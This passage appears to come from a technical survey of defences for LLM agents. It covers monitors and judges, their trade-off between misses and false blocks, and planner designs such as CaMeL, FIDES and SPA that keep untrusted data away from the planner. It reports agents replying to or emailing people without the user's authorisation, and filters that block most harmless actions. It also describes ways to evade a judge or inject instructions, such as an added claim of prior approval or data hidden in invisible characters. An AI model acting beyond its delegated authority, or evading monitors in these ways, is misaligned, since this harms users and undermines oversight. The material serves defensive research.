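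A clean audit also covers only the disclosures that α includes. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that ordinary replies from eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, carried statistical traces of secrets, and that judges reading only the text would miss these traces.

### Choosing the authorised view

Even "free or busy" leaves D unclear. A tentative appointment might count as either, and so might an hour the user has blocked out for travel. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that specifying D and α for realistic work can take substantial human judgement. A mistake in specifying them changes which disclosures count as violations, but no choice of D and α lets a single-run monitor detect violations of a nontrivial purpose rule without false alarms.

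The researchers' own audit shows how easily α can go wrong. They withdrew a finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was leaking the hidden reason after they read the outputs and saw that the slots were identical. Their software had been counting a word that happened to differ in the phrasing of the replies, which produced a signal that was statistically significant and stable across repetitions.

Xu measured the errors caused by making α too narrow or too broad. Models that compared only the requested piece of information caught 99.7% of leaks in that piece, but only 1.4% of leaks in a detail mentioned in passing. Models told to flag any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks in passing details, but also flagged 75.7% of clean cases, mostly because replies vary from run to run even without a leak.

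So far, we have treated a purpose as a limit on what may influence a disclosure. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) instead defines an action as being for a purpose if it belongs to an optimal plan for achieving that purpose. Under this definition, one run can sometimes prove a violation. In the paper's example, a physician sends a patient's record to a private practice that the physician owns and that only analyses X-rays. If the physician sends the record before taking an X-ray, the action cannot be for treatment. But sending it after the X-ray could be for treatment or for the physician's profit, and the log may look the same either way.

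## Filters that must judge what an action means

A monitor can enforce a spending cap just by adding up numbers. Other rules depend on what an action means, such as Ray's ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. It can be even harder to tell whether the user wanted an email sent, because the answer may not be in the email. Ray's enforceability theorem sets such uncertainty aside, but in practice the monitor relies on a judge, usually a language model or a trained classifier, which can let a violation through (a miss) or stop a harmless action (a false block).

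### When two situations look the same

Better judgement cannot remove errors that come from missing evidence. In the refund example, the agent's chance of paying a fraudulent request and its chance of refusing a legitimate one sum to 1. The pairwise theorem of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extends this to any action and any two situations that look the same to the agent, where one is legitimate and an attacker could produce the other without contradicting anything the agent has verified. An agent that makes no random choices always fails in one of the two situations.

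Extra caution therefore only trades one error for the other, and the better choice depends on how common and how costly each error is. Suppose 1 in 100 refund emails of this kind is fraudulent, each fraud costs $1,000, and each wrongful refusal costs $20 in staff time. Paying every request costs $10 per email on average, while refusing every request costs $19.80. If fraud rises to 1 in 40, as it may well do once attackers learn that the agent pays, paying costs $25 and refusing costs $19.50.

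Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not measure how often such pairs occur, but they expect them to become more common as agents work with less supervision. A filter's accuracy depends heavily on what it can see. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails and tested each email under two user instructions, one asking only for a summary and the other authorising replies. Sending a reply is wrong under the first instruction and right under the second, so a filter that reads only the email must misjudge one of the two cases.

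An agent that also reads the user's instruction has the evidence it needs, but may fail to use it. Llama-3.3-70B replied in over 97% of cases when the user had authorised replies, but also in about half of the cases when the user had not. SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model trained to resist injected instructions, did worse, with unauthorised replies in more than 85% of cases. The theorem does not make these errors unavoidable, because both models could read the instruction.

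### Evidence that tells them apart

The agent could check a cryptographic signature on the email, ask the user, or look up the claim in a trusted record. Each check removes only some of the pairs. A signature can show that Jane's account sent the refund request, but not that the head of department approved it. A record of approvals would settle that if the department keeps one and the attacker cannot write to it.

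Clearer instructions also help. In one test, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents a thread containing two requests, one within the authority the user had given the agent and one to email someone outside the organisation without approval. GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65 of 100 scenarios and GPT-5.4 in 34. When the user also stated that external emails needed sign-off, GPT-5.2 sent it in 12 and GPT-5.4 never did.

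An agent can use a record of earlier requests to infer what the user meant to delegate. With this record, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 7.0% of out-of-scope requests, down from 29.9% without it. Gemini 3 Pro improved less, from 32.2% to 24.2%. But an attacker who takes part in the early exchanges can also shape the record.

Ray tested how much it helps a judge to know where an instruction came from, using 123 pairs of tool calls. The call and the text of the instruction were identical within each pair, but one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted tool output. A judge that sees only the call must score both the same, so it can do no better than chance at picking out the unauthorised one. When also given the source, a judge with 7 billion parameters scored 96.7%, counting ties as half. Smaller judges made little or no use of the source. One with 3 billion parameters scored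 56.1%, and one with half a billion stayed at 50%.

### The best trade-off for fixed evidence

Most harmful and harmless actions look neither identical nor completely different. For evidence x, such as the text of an email or a judge's score, the likelihood ratio is

L(x) = P(x | violation) / P(x | harmless action).

A likelihood-ratio test blocks an action when L(x) is above some cutoff, and may block with a fixed probability when L(x) equals the cutoff. Ray's second theorem shows that these tests attain the Neyman–Pearson limit, the lowest rate of false blocks for a given rate of misses.

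To see why, suppose another rule catches the same share of violations as the test. Where the two differ, the other rule allows some cases above the cutoff and blocks some below it. It must catch as many extra violations below the cutoff as it misses above it. But blocking cases below the cutoff stops more harmless actions per violation caught than blocking cases above it, so the other rule cannot produce fewer false blocks than the test.

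Ray uses a simple artificial judge as an example. Its scores for harmless actions follow a bell curve centred on 0, and its scores for violations follow one centred on 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio, so the best rule blocks every action whose score is above some cutoff. The normal distribution then gives these trade-offs:

| Violations missed | Cutoff score | Harmless actions blocked |
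|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 11% |
| 5% | 0.86 | 20% |
| 1% | 0.17 | 43% |

This judge is quite good by the usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC). Its AUC is 0.96, which means a random violation has a 96% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless action, compared with 50% for guessing. But if the operator can tolerate at most 5% misses and 10% false blocks, no cutoff meets both limits. The centres of the two curves are 2.5 apart and would have to be at least 2.93 apart.

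Repeated attempts make it more likely that a violation gets through. If an attacker makes the agent propose 20 violations and the judge misses each independently with probability 5%, at least one gets through 64% of the time. The judge can miss only about 0.26% of violations if that probability is to fall to 5%, and it will then block 62% of harmless actions.

No method that uses the same evidence can beat this limit. Real judges usually do worse than the best possible test on the text they read, so combining them can still help. When Ray averaged three judges, the AUC was 0.839, versus 0.814 for the best single judge, but Ray did not test whether this gain was due to chance.

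A wrapper can also lose evidence by judging each probability separately. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a message that draws on two earlier ones, which a classifier considers confidential with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that applies a cutoff of 0.5 to each would treat both as safe. Yet the chance that at least one is confidential is 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.70 if they are not. The paper's monitor computes an upper bound on the combined risk that holds whether or not the two are independent. It may block too much, because the true risk could also be as low as 0.45. The bound also assumes that attackers cannot change the classifier's error rates.

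Easy test cases can make filters look more reliable than they are. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examines detectors that read a language model's internal activity to recognise harmful requests. Their AUC was at least 0.996 when harmful and harmless requests came from different sources, but fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 on pairs matched for topic and wording. At a setting that blocked over 95% of one set of attacks, a detector also blocked 60% to 68% of the prompts in XSTest, a test set for excessive refusals.

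### Blocking changes the next proposal

The frontier is based on the assumption that the actions an agent proposes do not depend on what the monitor did before. But an agent whose email is blocked may rephrase it, try another tool or give up. Ray proves that, in general, no amount of testing without blocking can reveal the true trade-off.

The proof compares two agents that each propose two actions to a monitor that cannot tell harmless actions from violations. The first action is a violation half the time, though the proof allows any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Agent A's second action is always harmless. Agent B's second action is harmless if the monitor allowed the first, but is a violation half the time if the monitor blocked it. A monitor that must prevent every violation has to block the first action of both agents. It can then allow agent A's second action, so it blocks 0.5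 harmless actions on average, but it must also block agent B's second action, which raises the average to 1. The two agents behave identically in runs without blocking, so no analysis of data from those runs can give the right average for each.

A developer who knows how the agent responds to blocks can build that knowledge into the monitor. In another of Ray's examples, an agent tries once more after a block, and the second proposal always gets the same low score. That second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first had a high score, but only 2% of the time if the first had a low score. With the risk of a violation held to 5%, the best monitor that remembers the first score blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for the best monitor that uses only the current score and the step number.

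### Judges on paper and monitors in use

Ray first tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them user tasks and 35 the goals of injected attacks. AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models did not reliably do better. The judges saw only the instructions, not the history that would show who gave them, so these figures do not measure how well the same models could do with better evidence.

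Conformal calibration then set each judge's cutoff so that the judge would miss at most a chosen share of violations, the target. The method ranks n known violations by score and places the cutoff at position (n + 1) × target, rounded down. Its guarantee holds on average, if future violations resemble the known ones. If the position rounds down to zero, the monitor blocks everything. With a 5% target, this happened for all 23 judges, because each calibration used 17 of the 35 violations, and 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero. A 5% target needs at least 19 violations, so the result reflects the small sample more than the quality of the judges. For an agent that takes 20 steps, dividing the 5% among the steps would raise the minimum to 399, although calibrating on whole runs avoids the division.

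Relaxing the target to 10% gave a usable but poor cutoff. At that cutoff, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

Calibration also fails if attackers change how violations look. Ray added a short claim of prior approval to each of the 35 violations and kept the cutoff fixed. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, and for the other three the change could have been due to chance. Such a claim would not affect the spending cap, because the cap doesn't depend on a judge's reading of the text.

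Ray then ran a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, through 949 AgentDojo episodes under each of three conditions:

| Monitor | Successful attacks | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, cutoff 0.7 | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, cutoff 0.5 | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The 3B judge clearly reduced attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the 560 office episodes, no attack succeeded even without a monitor, yet this judge blocked 85% of the calls, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B judge's reduction in attacks was not statistically significant. The two monitors differ in both model and cutoff, so the comparison does not show that smaller judges are safer.

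AUC predicted these outcomes poorly. On the banking instructions, Gemma-2-9B had an AUC of 0.92 and the 3B judge 0.73. In the banking episodes, however, the 3B judge stopped all 12 attacks by blocking 91% of calls. Gemma-2-9B blocked 35% of calls at the strictest cutoff tested, and 9 attacks still succeeded.

A further 389 paired episodes tested whether blocking could itself cause attacks. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the monitor and 5 succeeded only with it. Those 5 are some evidence that blocking redirected the agent, but not the proof Ray takes them to be, because the system did not give identical results when rerun. Between the two experiments, successful attacks on the same tasks fell from 45 to 38 without the monitor and rose from 4 to 9 with it.

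### Filters that read only the output or the prompt

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, ask whether a filter can reliably judge the meaning of a model's output. For outputs that are programs, Rice's theorem already rules out a perfect filter. Since real outputs have a maximum length, they also prove a result for texts of bounded length, under four assumptions:

- The filter sees only the output.
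- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- The user may know how to decode the output, and the filter does not know which code the user has in mind.
- If a text is forbidden, so is any coded version that its recipient can decode.

Under these assumptions, the filter must permit every text or none. If it forbids some text b, it must also forbid any other text a, because some reversible code turns b into a and the filter cannot rule out that a is an encoding of b.

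The theorem applies to filters that must catch every forbidden output. A filter that is allowed some misses can assume that an ordinary-looking sentence has its ordinary meaning, and its performance then depends on how often users ask for coded answers. A filter that also reads the request may see the code, and Glukhov and colleagues say that their output theorem does not cover this case. They also point out that permitted outputs from separate conversations can combine into a forbidden one, which a filter that judges each output alone would not catch. For agents, the theorem matters most for messages, because a payment to the wrong account does the same damage however the model describes it.

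*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are problems that nobody can solve in less than a set time. The models it constructs may be contrived, so the theorem does not show that filters must fail for any model in use. It does show that a filter can fall short of Ray's frontier in practice, because it may lack the time to interpret the evidence even when the prompt contains all of it.

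### Evidence that an attacker can copy

A filter that judges requests may face users who are attackers. A security professional and a criminal might ask the same question about a software flaw, and the same answer would help both. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, a paper from July 2026, assumes that an attacker can imitate both a harmless request and the conversation before it. It derives exactly how little a model can help attackers, in the worst case, while still giving useful answers. It concludes that, for such questions, a model cannot combine useful capability, reliable safety and open access.

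In the simplest case, an attacker copies the professional's request and history perfectly. By the pairwise theorem, the model must then answer both with the same probability, so a model that answers 95% of professionals also answers 95% of these attackers. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, find a related trade-off in a game where an AI gives advice that both a defender and an attacker can read.

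The paper on copyable context proposes adding trusted credentials, which are hard to copy and help predict what the user will do with the answer. How useful they are depends on how many professionals and attackers hold them. If 90% of professionals and 2% of attackers have a credential, a model that answers only credential holders serves those shares of each group. To serve 95% of professionals, it would also have to answer half of the requests that come without a credential, and it would then help 51% of attackers.

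## Planners that never read untrusted data

A filter that reads an attacker's text may misjudge it. Developers can instead keep the text away from the planner, the model that can call tools, so that injected instructions never reach it. The planner then has to work on emails and web pages without reading them.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models to keep untrusted data away from the planner. The planner talks to the user and calls tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools, because an attacker might take it over. A controller, which is an ordinary program, passes requests between them. It stores each piece of untrusted text under a name and shows the planner only the name.

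Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planner asks for the last email. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and tells the planner that VAR1 exists.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address in VAR1. The controller runs this query and stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The planner asks the mail tool to send a reminder to VAR2. The controller fills in the address and sends the message.

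If the email also contains an order to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may obey, but it can only return text. Willison allowed one exception to the rule that the planner sees only names. It may also see an answer from a fixed list of categories, once the controller has checked that the answer is on the list.

Willison nevertheless called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection.

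### From hidden values to written programs

The design protects the control flow, meaning which actions run and in what order, but not the data flow, meaning which values those actions receive as arguments. An attacker who wrote the email cannot add a step, but can supply a different address for Bob.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025 (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). In their example, the agent gets a document's name and the recipient's address from a file of meeting notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can have the document sent to themselves, even though the planner takes exactly the steps the user wanted.

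Their system, CaMeL, has the planner write a whole program, in a restricted form of Python, before it runs. For Bob's reminder, the program might be:

```
email = get_latest_email()
address = quarantined("Find Bob's address", email)
send(to=address, text="Reminder: meeting tomorrow")
```

CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. It marks the email as untrusted, and therefore also the address taken from it. Before the last line runs, a policy checks the recipient. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can stop or ask the user.

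FIDES, the planner built by Costa and colleagues, chooses one call at a time instead. It hides a value only if showing it would lower the trust label of the conversation history. The planner can see the sender's address if the mail server has authenticated it. If Bob's address appears only in the body of the email, the planner sees only a name standing in for the body, sends that name to the quarantined model and gets back a name standing in for the address. A policy can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted message text.

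The FIDES planner can also read a hidden value, but the history then becomes untrusted and the policy may block later calls. This gives it more freedom than a planner that must decide everything in advance, but one unnecessary read could keep it from finishing the task.

### A formal model of planners

Costa and colleagues model a planner as a function that takes its current state and the latest message, and returns a new state and one of three actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish with a response. A tool takes the datastore d, which holds all the emails, files and other records, and returns a result and possibly a changed datastore. A loop carries out each action and passes the outcome back to the planner.

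The basic planner's state is the conversation history, which includes every tool result. The variable-passing planner also has a private memory. When a tool returns a value v, the planner picks a new name x, stores v under x and adds only x to the history. If the model later uses x as an argument, the planner substitutes v just before the call.

A planner realises a task under a given model if, for every possible datastore d, the actions it takes are among those that solve the task for d. Costa and colleagues split the data-independent tasks in two, according to whether a model has to read any untrusted text, which gives three classes:

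- **Data independent.** "Read my top three emails and send them as a Slack message." No model has to read the emails.
- **Data independent with a quarantined model.** "Summarise my top three emails and send the summary as a Slack message." A model has to read the emails, but the sequence of calls is the same whatever they contain.
- **Data dependent.** "Read my top three emails and, if one asks for a meeting, create the event." The right calls depend on the emails.

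Under the formal definition, a task is data independent if one sequence of calls and one final response solve it for every datastore. Read literally, this excludes even forwarding three emails, because the text of the Slack message differs between mailboxes. The definition fits these examples if the sequence records the argument as "the result of the first call" instead of the text itself.

### Why data-dependent tasks are out of reach

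Costa and colleagues state, without proving it as a theorem, that the variable-passing planner can do only data-independent tasks if it cannot look inside its variables. This can be proved in the same way as the basic result about Jane's email, with variable names in place of the email's contents.

We assume that the planner picks every call itself, that its model is deterministic, and that nothing it sees depends on the hidden values. We then compare its runs on two datastores, d and d′.

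1. Before the first call, the planner has seen only the user's request, so it picks the same call in both runs.
2. The tool may return different results, but the planner stores them under the same name. The two histories therefore stay identical.
3. From identical histories, the planner picks the same next call, with the same names as arguments. By induction, the two runs match at every later step.

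The planner therefore produces the same sequence of calls for every datastore. If that sequence solved the task for every datastore, the task would be data independent. So this planner cannot solve a data-dependent task for every datastore, however capable its model. Adding a quarantined model makes no difference, as long as the planner sees only names for that model's answers too. If the planner chooses at random, its probabilities are the same for every datastore, so the earlier bound of 1/k applies.

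The assumption that nothing visible depends on hidden values is easy to break. Costa and colleagues show a run in which the user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The variable-passing planner hides the text of each message but leaves the lists intact, so the model can complete this data-dependent task by counting the entries in each list. Anyone who can post in a channel can change its count, and so influence which channel Alice is added to. For the proof to apply, the system must also hide list lengths, error messages and anything else that varies with the untrusted data.

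### Plans that branch and loop

The proof also assumes that the planner picks each call. A program written in advance can leave that choice to a hidden value:

```
if quarantined("Does any email ask for a meeting?", emails):
    create_event(quarantined("Extract the details", emails))
```

The planner never reads an email and writes the same program for every mailbox, but the program creates the event only when someone has asked for a meeting. Step 3 of the proof fails here because the program's next call depends on the quarantined model's answer. A planner can therefore do a data-dependent task if it can foresee the possible cases and write a branch for each.

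It can even do tasks whose cases it cannot foresee, using a loop:

1. Give the quarantined model the user's request and everything that has happened so far, and ask which tool to call next and with what arguments.
2. Make that call and add the result to the record.
3. Repeat until the quarantined model answers that the job is done.

A plan that gets each tool call from the quarantined model and then runs it is the ordinary agent loop with that model in the planner's place. The quarantined model still has no direct access to tools, but its answers determine every call. If the plan and the ordinary agent use the same model and prompts, they make the same calls at every step. The plan can therefore do every task the ordinary agent can do, including "do what Jane's email says", and every prompt injection that works on the ordinary agent also works on the plan.

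To state the trade-off more generally, let S(u) be the set of call sequences that a plan for request u can produce. The planner writes the plan before any untrusted text can affect it, so every run stays within S(u). A plan without branches has one sequence, the meeting plan has two, and the loop allows every possible sequence. Suppose there are k possible emails, and no sequence is acceptable for more than one of them. Any plan that handles them all must allow at least k sequences, and an attacker who writes the email can choose among those k, which gives the attacker log₂ k bits of influence over the control flow.

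This influence seems tolerable for the meeting request, because an attacker can cause an unwanted calendar event but cannot make the agent send money. For an open-ended request, the plan must allow so many sequences of actions that fixing it in advance protects very little.

The planning language can make the loop harder to express. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the planner writes a complete plan using only six kinds of step, and a checker examines it before any tool runs. Each tool step must name its tool, and values created inside a branch or loop cannot leave it. Suppose a plan lets the quarantined model choose among ten tools five times in a row, with each choice depending on the earlier results. Unless it saved notes through a tool, the plan would need 10⁵ = 100,000 final branches.

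SPA's checker also treats everything inside a branch as influenced by the value the branch tests, much as the typing rules raise pc. If the calendar tool requires trusted input, the checker rejects the meeting plan, even though the planner wrote both branches. Such checks make data-dependent tasks impossible again whenever they need a protected action.

The same choice arises in FIDES. In one run, the user asks the agent to book a hotel if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews and answers "true", the planner reveals that answer, and the agent makes the booking. The benchmark tests use a policy that requires a trusted history for bookings, so revealing the answer would block the booking under that policy. FIDES can also make an exception for short answers such as yes or no, which gives the attacker a limited number of bits of influence.

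### What untrusted values can do inside a fixed plan

Even a plan with a single sequence of calls can use untrusted values as arguments. This makes the design useful, because the agent can forward a document, summarise a thread or reply to a customer. It also allows attacks that do not change the control flow.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that must reply to an email with the information the sender wants. The planner can fix the steps in advance: read the email, search the mailbox, write a reply and send it. But an attacker's email can still steer the search towards sensitive information and get the quarantined model to hide it in the reply, for example in invisible characters.

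The harm an attacker can do through a tool's arguments depends on the tool. If an assistant that manages files commits to using only a search command and a move command, an injection could still make it search for confidential files and move them to a public drive. A tool that runs code is worse, because the one-step plan "run whatever commands the quarantined model writes" has a fixed control flow but lets an attacker do anything the tool can do. A fixed sequence of tool calls therefore protects little unless each tool is narrow or a policy also checks its arguments.

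Girrens and Wang's experiments show both the protection and this gap. With the information-flow checks off, 4 of 949 AgentDojo attacks succeeded, all on one banking task. Costa and colleagues say this task requires the agent to schedule a payment by reading and following the instructions in a file. With the checks on, none of the attacks succeeded.

Untrusted values can also cause harm in later requests. Suppose that on Monday a user asks the agent to save the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday asks it to pay the invoice. If the planner sees the saved text on Tuesday, an instruction hidden in the invoice can affect the new plan. SPA therefore stores the text with its original label and shows later planners only a description of it. Girrens and Wang tested this by splitting AgentDojo tasks into several requests. With the checks off, the agent completed 62.5% of tasks when it saw only descriptions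 and 65.9% when it saw the stored values, so hiding the values lowered the completion rate only slightly. The attacks in this test were not designed to wait for a later request, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the design resists attacks that are.

### Six patterns and what each gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought it unlikely that general-purpose agents could offer reliable guarantees with the language models of 2025. They instead recommended agents that deliberately cannot do arbitrary tasks. In their designs, once a model has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns:

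| Pattern | What the agent gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests the developer did not foresee | Almost nothing through tool results |
| Plan-then-execute: the model fixes its calls before reading any data | Choosing a call in light of earlier results | Change arguments, such as the text of an email |
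| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Tasks that do not split into separate documents | Have a malicious document misclassified |
| Dual model: the planner handles untrusted values by name | Tasks for which the planner cannot form a plan without reading | Change the hidden values |
| Code-then-execute: the planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Revising the program after seeing the results | Change the data that the program handles |
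| Context-minimisation: the system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Details of the prompt that the reply might have used | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

The last pattern addresses a different threat, an injection in the user's own prompt. For example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and tries to talk it into a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's words before the model presents the result.

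In the case studies, this restriction limits some agents more than others. An assistant that answers questions from a database normally looks at the results of one query before deciding whether it needs another. If it has to write its program without seeing any results, it can still run a query and plot the data, but it can't judge whether the results answer the question. Map-reduce works well for an assistant that sorts files. One model reads each file and returns a category, and the planner moves the file without seeing its contents. A malicious file can at worst affect where it is placed.

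For email and calendar assistants, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data. The plan may still need a loop, for example to notify all of a user's regular collaborators, because the planner does not know in advance how many there are. Costa and colleagues classify only 2 of AgentDojo's 40 workspace tasks and 2 of its 20 travel tasks as data dependent, but 7 of its 16 banking tasks and 9 of its 21 Slack tasks. These counts mostly support Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' view for office work, but the view does not extend to assistants in general.

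### Results on AgentDojo

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security in its original evaluation, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In a later rerun, *SecureClaw* (2026) connected CaMeL's released code to the benchmark through an adapter and found that it completed 29 of 97 tasks (30%) when no attack was present. None of 629 attacks succeeded. Some of the difference in completion rates may come from the adapter or the configuration, so neither number measures the design alone.

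Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policy checks. Turning the checks on halved the share of tasks it completed. The planner cannot read untrusted data in either condition, so this loss comes from the policies rather than from hiding the data.

The table uses results from Costa and colleagues to show how many percentage points lower FIDES scored with its checks on than the basic planner scored without any. Both used the same model and faced no attacks. The last row weights each group by its number of tasks.

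| Tasks | Share that is data dependent | Points lost with GPT-4o | Points lost with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5% | 16 | 6 |
| Travel | 10% | 29 | 14 |
| Banking | 44% | 46 | 40 |
| Slack | 43% | 46 | 33 |
| All 97 tasks | 21% | 30 | 19 |

FIDES's loss with GPT-4o was larger than the data-dependent tasks could explain, but with o1, a stronger reasoning model, the loss was close to the share of data-dependent tasks. This suggests that weak planning caused about a third of GPT-4o's loss, and that the architecture and its policy caused most of the loss that remained with o1. The match is only approximate, because FIDES with o1 still failed some data-independent tasks and completed some data-dependent ones.

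Benchmark scores can also exceed what the proof allows. The proof requires success on every possible datastore, but AgentDojo tests each task on only one set of records, so a lucky guess counts. No travel task is possible by the proof's standard unless a model reads some untrusted text, but the plain variable-passing planner, which has no quarantined model, completed 43% of them with GPT-4o. In some cases, it guessed which hotel had the best rating without seeing any ratings. In a banking task, it had to find the price of a New Year's gift and treated the only payment dated January 1 as the gift. With o1, the same planner completed 2% of the travel tasks, presumably because it guessed less.

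### Failures of planning and costs of policy

Costa and colleagues reviewed the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o and found that many failures were intended. For example, one banking task required the agent to follow instructions in a file. Other failures were avoidable. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but the planner fetched a list of channels anyway, which made its history untrusted. In other tasks, the planner used the wrong variable names or did not use the quarantined model when it should have.

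A planner can avoid some of these mistakes if it knows the rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, which is built on FIDES. Prudentia gives the planner its history's label and each tool's requirements, and makes it justify inspecting a hidden value before it does so. Using o3-mini and no human help, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES under the same policies. On data-independent tasks, the gain was up to 25 points. For data-dependent tasks, Prudentia can prompt the user to endorse an untrusted email, which adds a human decision to the proof's premises.

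Hiding untrusted text can help an agent do its job. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments or upvote posts on simulated websites that contain injections. These tasks are all data independent. With o1, Prudentia completed 85.4% of the GitLab tasks, compared with 62.5% for an undefended agent. The injected text often confused the undefended agent. No attack succeeded against Prudentia, and it never needed human approval.

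Some of the loss comes from policies that are stricter than fixed control flow requires. SPA refuses a call if any argument is less trusted than the tool requires, so it can reject a plan that only sends someone a summary of an email. In Girrens and Wang's tests, the checks rejected about 53% of plans, far more than the 21% of tasks that are data dependent, and reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 53.0% to 29.0%. The basic result explains this loss, because summarising an email for someone else becomes a data-dependent task once the text of a message counts as a protected output, since no single summary is right for every email.

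*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies within one enforcement system, FORGE. Agents completed 33.2% of AgentDojo tasks with the policy from FIDES and 62.5% with another policy, which tracks where data came from. Both policies kept successful attacks below 1%, so the stricter FIDES policy lowered task completion by 29 percentage points without a visible benefit against these attacks. The two guarantees may still differ, because a benchmark includes only some of the attacks that a policy might have to stop.

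## Computer-use agents that plan before they see the screen

The planners described so far call tools with fixed names and documented effects. A computer-use agent operates ordinary software through screenshots, mouse clicks and keystrokes. It normally looks at the screen before each action, because the same click can open a menu or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. But the screen can also show text written by an attacker, for example in an advertisement or forum post. Hiding the screen from the planner would keep injected instructions away from it, but would also seem to leave it unable to do anything.

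To test this, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* so that the planner writes a complete branching program without seeing the screen. A quarantined vision model supplies details the program needs as it runs, such as the position of a button, but cannot add steps.

### Observe, verify, act

Suppose the user asks for this month's weather forecast for Manchester. The planner doesn't know whether a browser is open, so its plan has to work either way. It organises each stage of the plan in three steps:

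1. Observe: the program asks the vision model to describe the screen.
2. Verify: another quarantined model call compares the description with a condition that the planner wrote in advance, such as "a weather website is open". It answers OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. Act: if the answer is OK, the program asks the vision model to find the link to the monthly forecast and clicks the position it returns. Otherwise, the program tests the next condition, such as "a browser is open on some other page", and follows the steps for that case.

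After a click, the program checks whether the screen has changed. If it hasn't, the program can search for the link again using a different description. The planner never receives any of these results. Foerster and colleagues call the method NOVA, for "navigating via observation, verification and action".

### Listing the possible screens

The proof for data-dependent tasks does not rule this out, because the program chooses each call while it runs. A plan can succeed if, at every stage, the planner can divide the possible screens into a finite list of cases and write suitable steps for each, and the vision model can tell which case applies. The cases can be broad. For example, "a cookie notice is visible" covers notices on thousands of websites, and the same few steps deal with most of them.

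Some tasks are hard to plan before seeing the screen. In one, the agent starts on drugs.com and has to browse the natural products database. The site's search returns no link with that title. The right page is under a list of drug categories, and a person would find it by trying likely links and going back when they led nowhere. A planner that doesn't know the site has to guess the route. The plan could instead have the vision model repeatedly choose the next link, but that would bring back the ordinary agent loop.

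Even when the planner can foresee every case, a run with k independent yes-or-no conditions can follow up to 2ᵏ paths, or 1,024 for ten conditions. If each answer changes everything that follows, the program needs a separate ending for every combination. Each condition adds only a few lines if the program can deal with it and then carry on as before, for example by closing a cookie notice.

The planner is also more likely to miss something on a long task. If a plan has a 95% chance of handling each screen correctly, independently of the others, it has only a 46% chance of handling all 15 screens in a 15-screen task correctly.

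Foerster and colleagues compared plans for AgentDojo, where tools have names and typed results, with plans for OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. These are averages per plan:

| Plans | Lines of code | Tool calls | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 52 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| OSWorld, generic instructions | 72 | 19.8 | 11.3 |
| OSWorld, NOVA | 213 | 41.1 | 39.7 |

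Roughly half the steps in a NOVA plan are fallbacks that a given run never uses. In the NOVA plans, 9% of branches tested values internal to the plan, such as loop counters, compared with 79% in the AgentDojo plans. Nearly all the other NOVA branches depended on what happened on the screen.

### How many tasks survive

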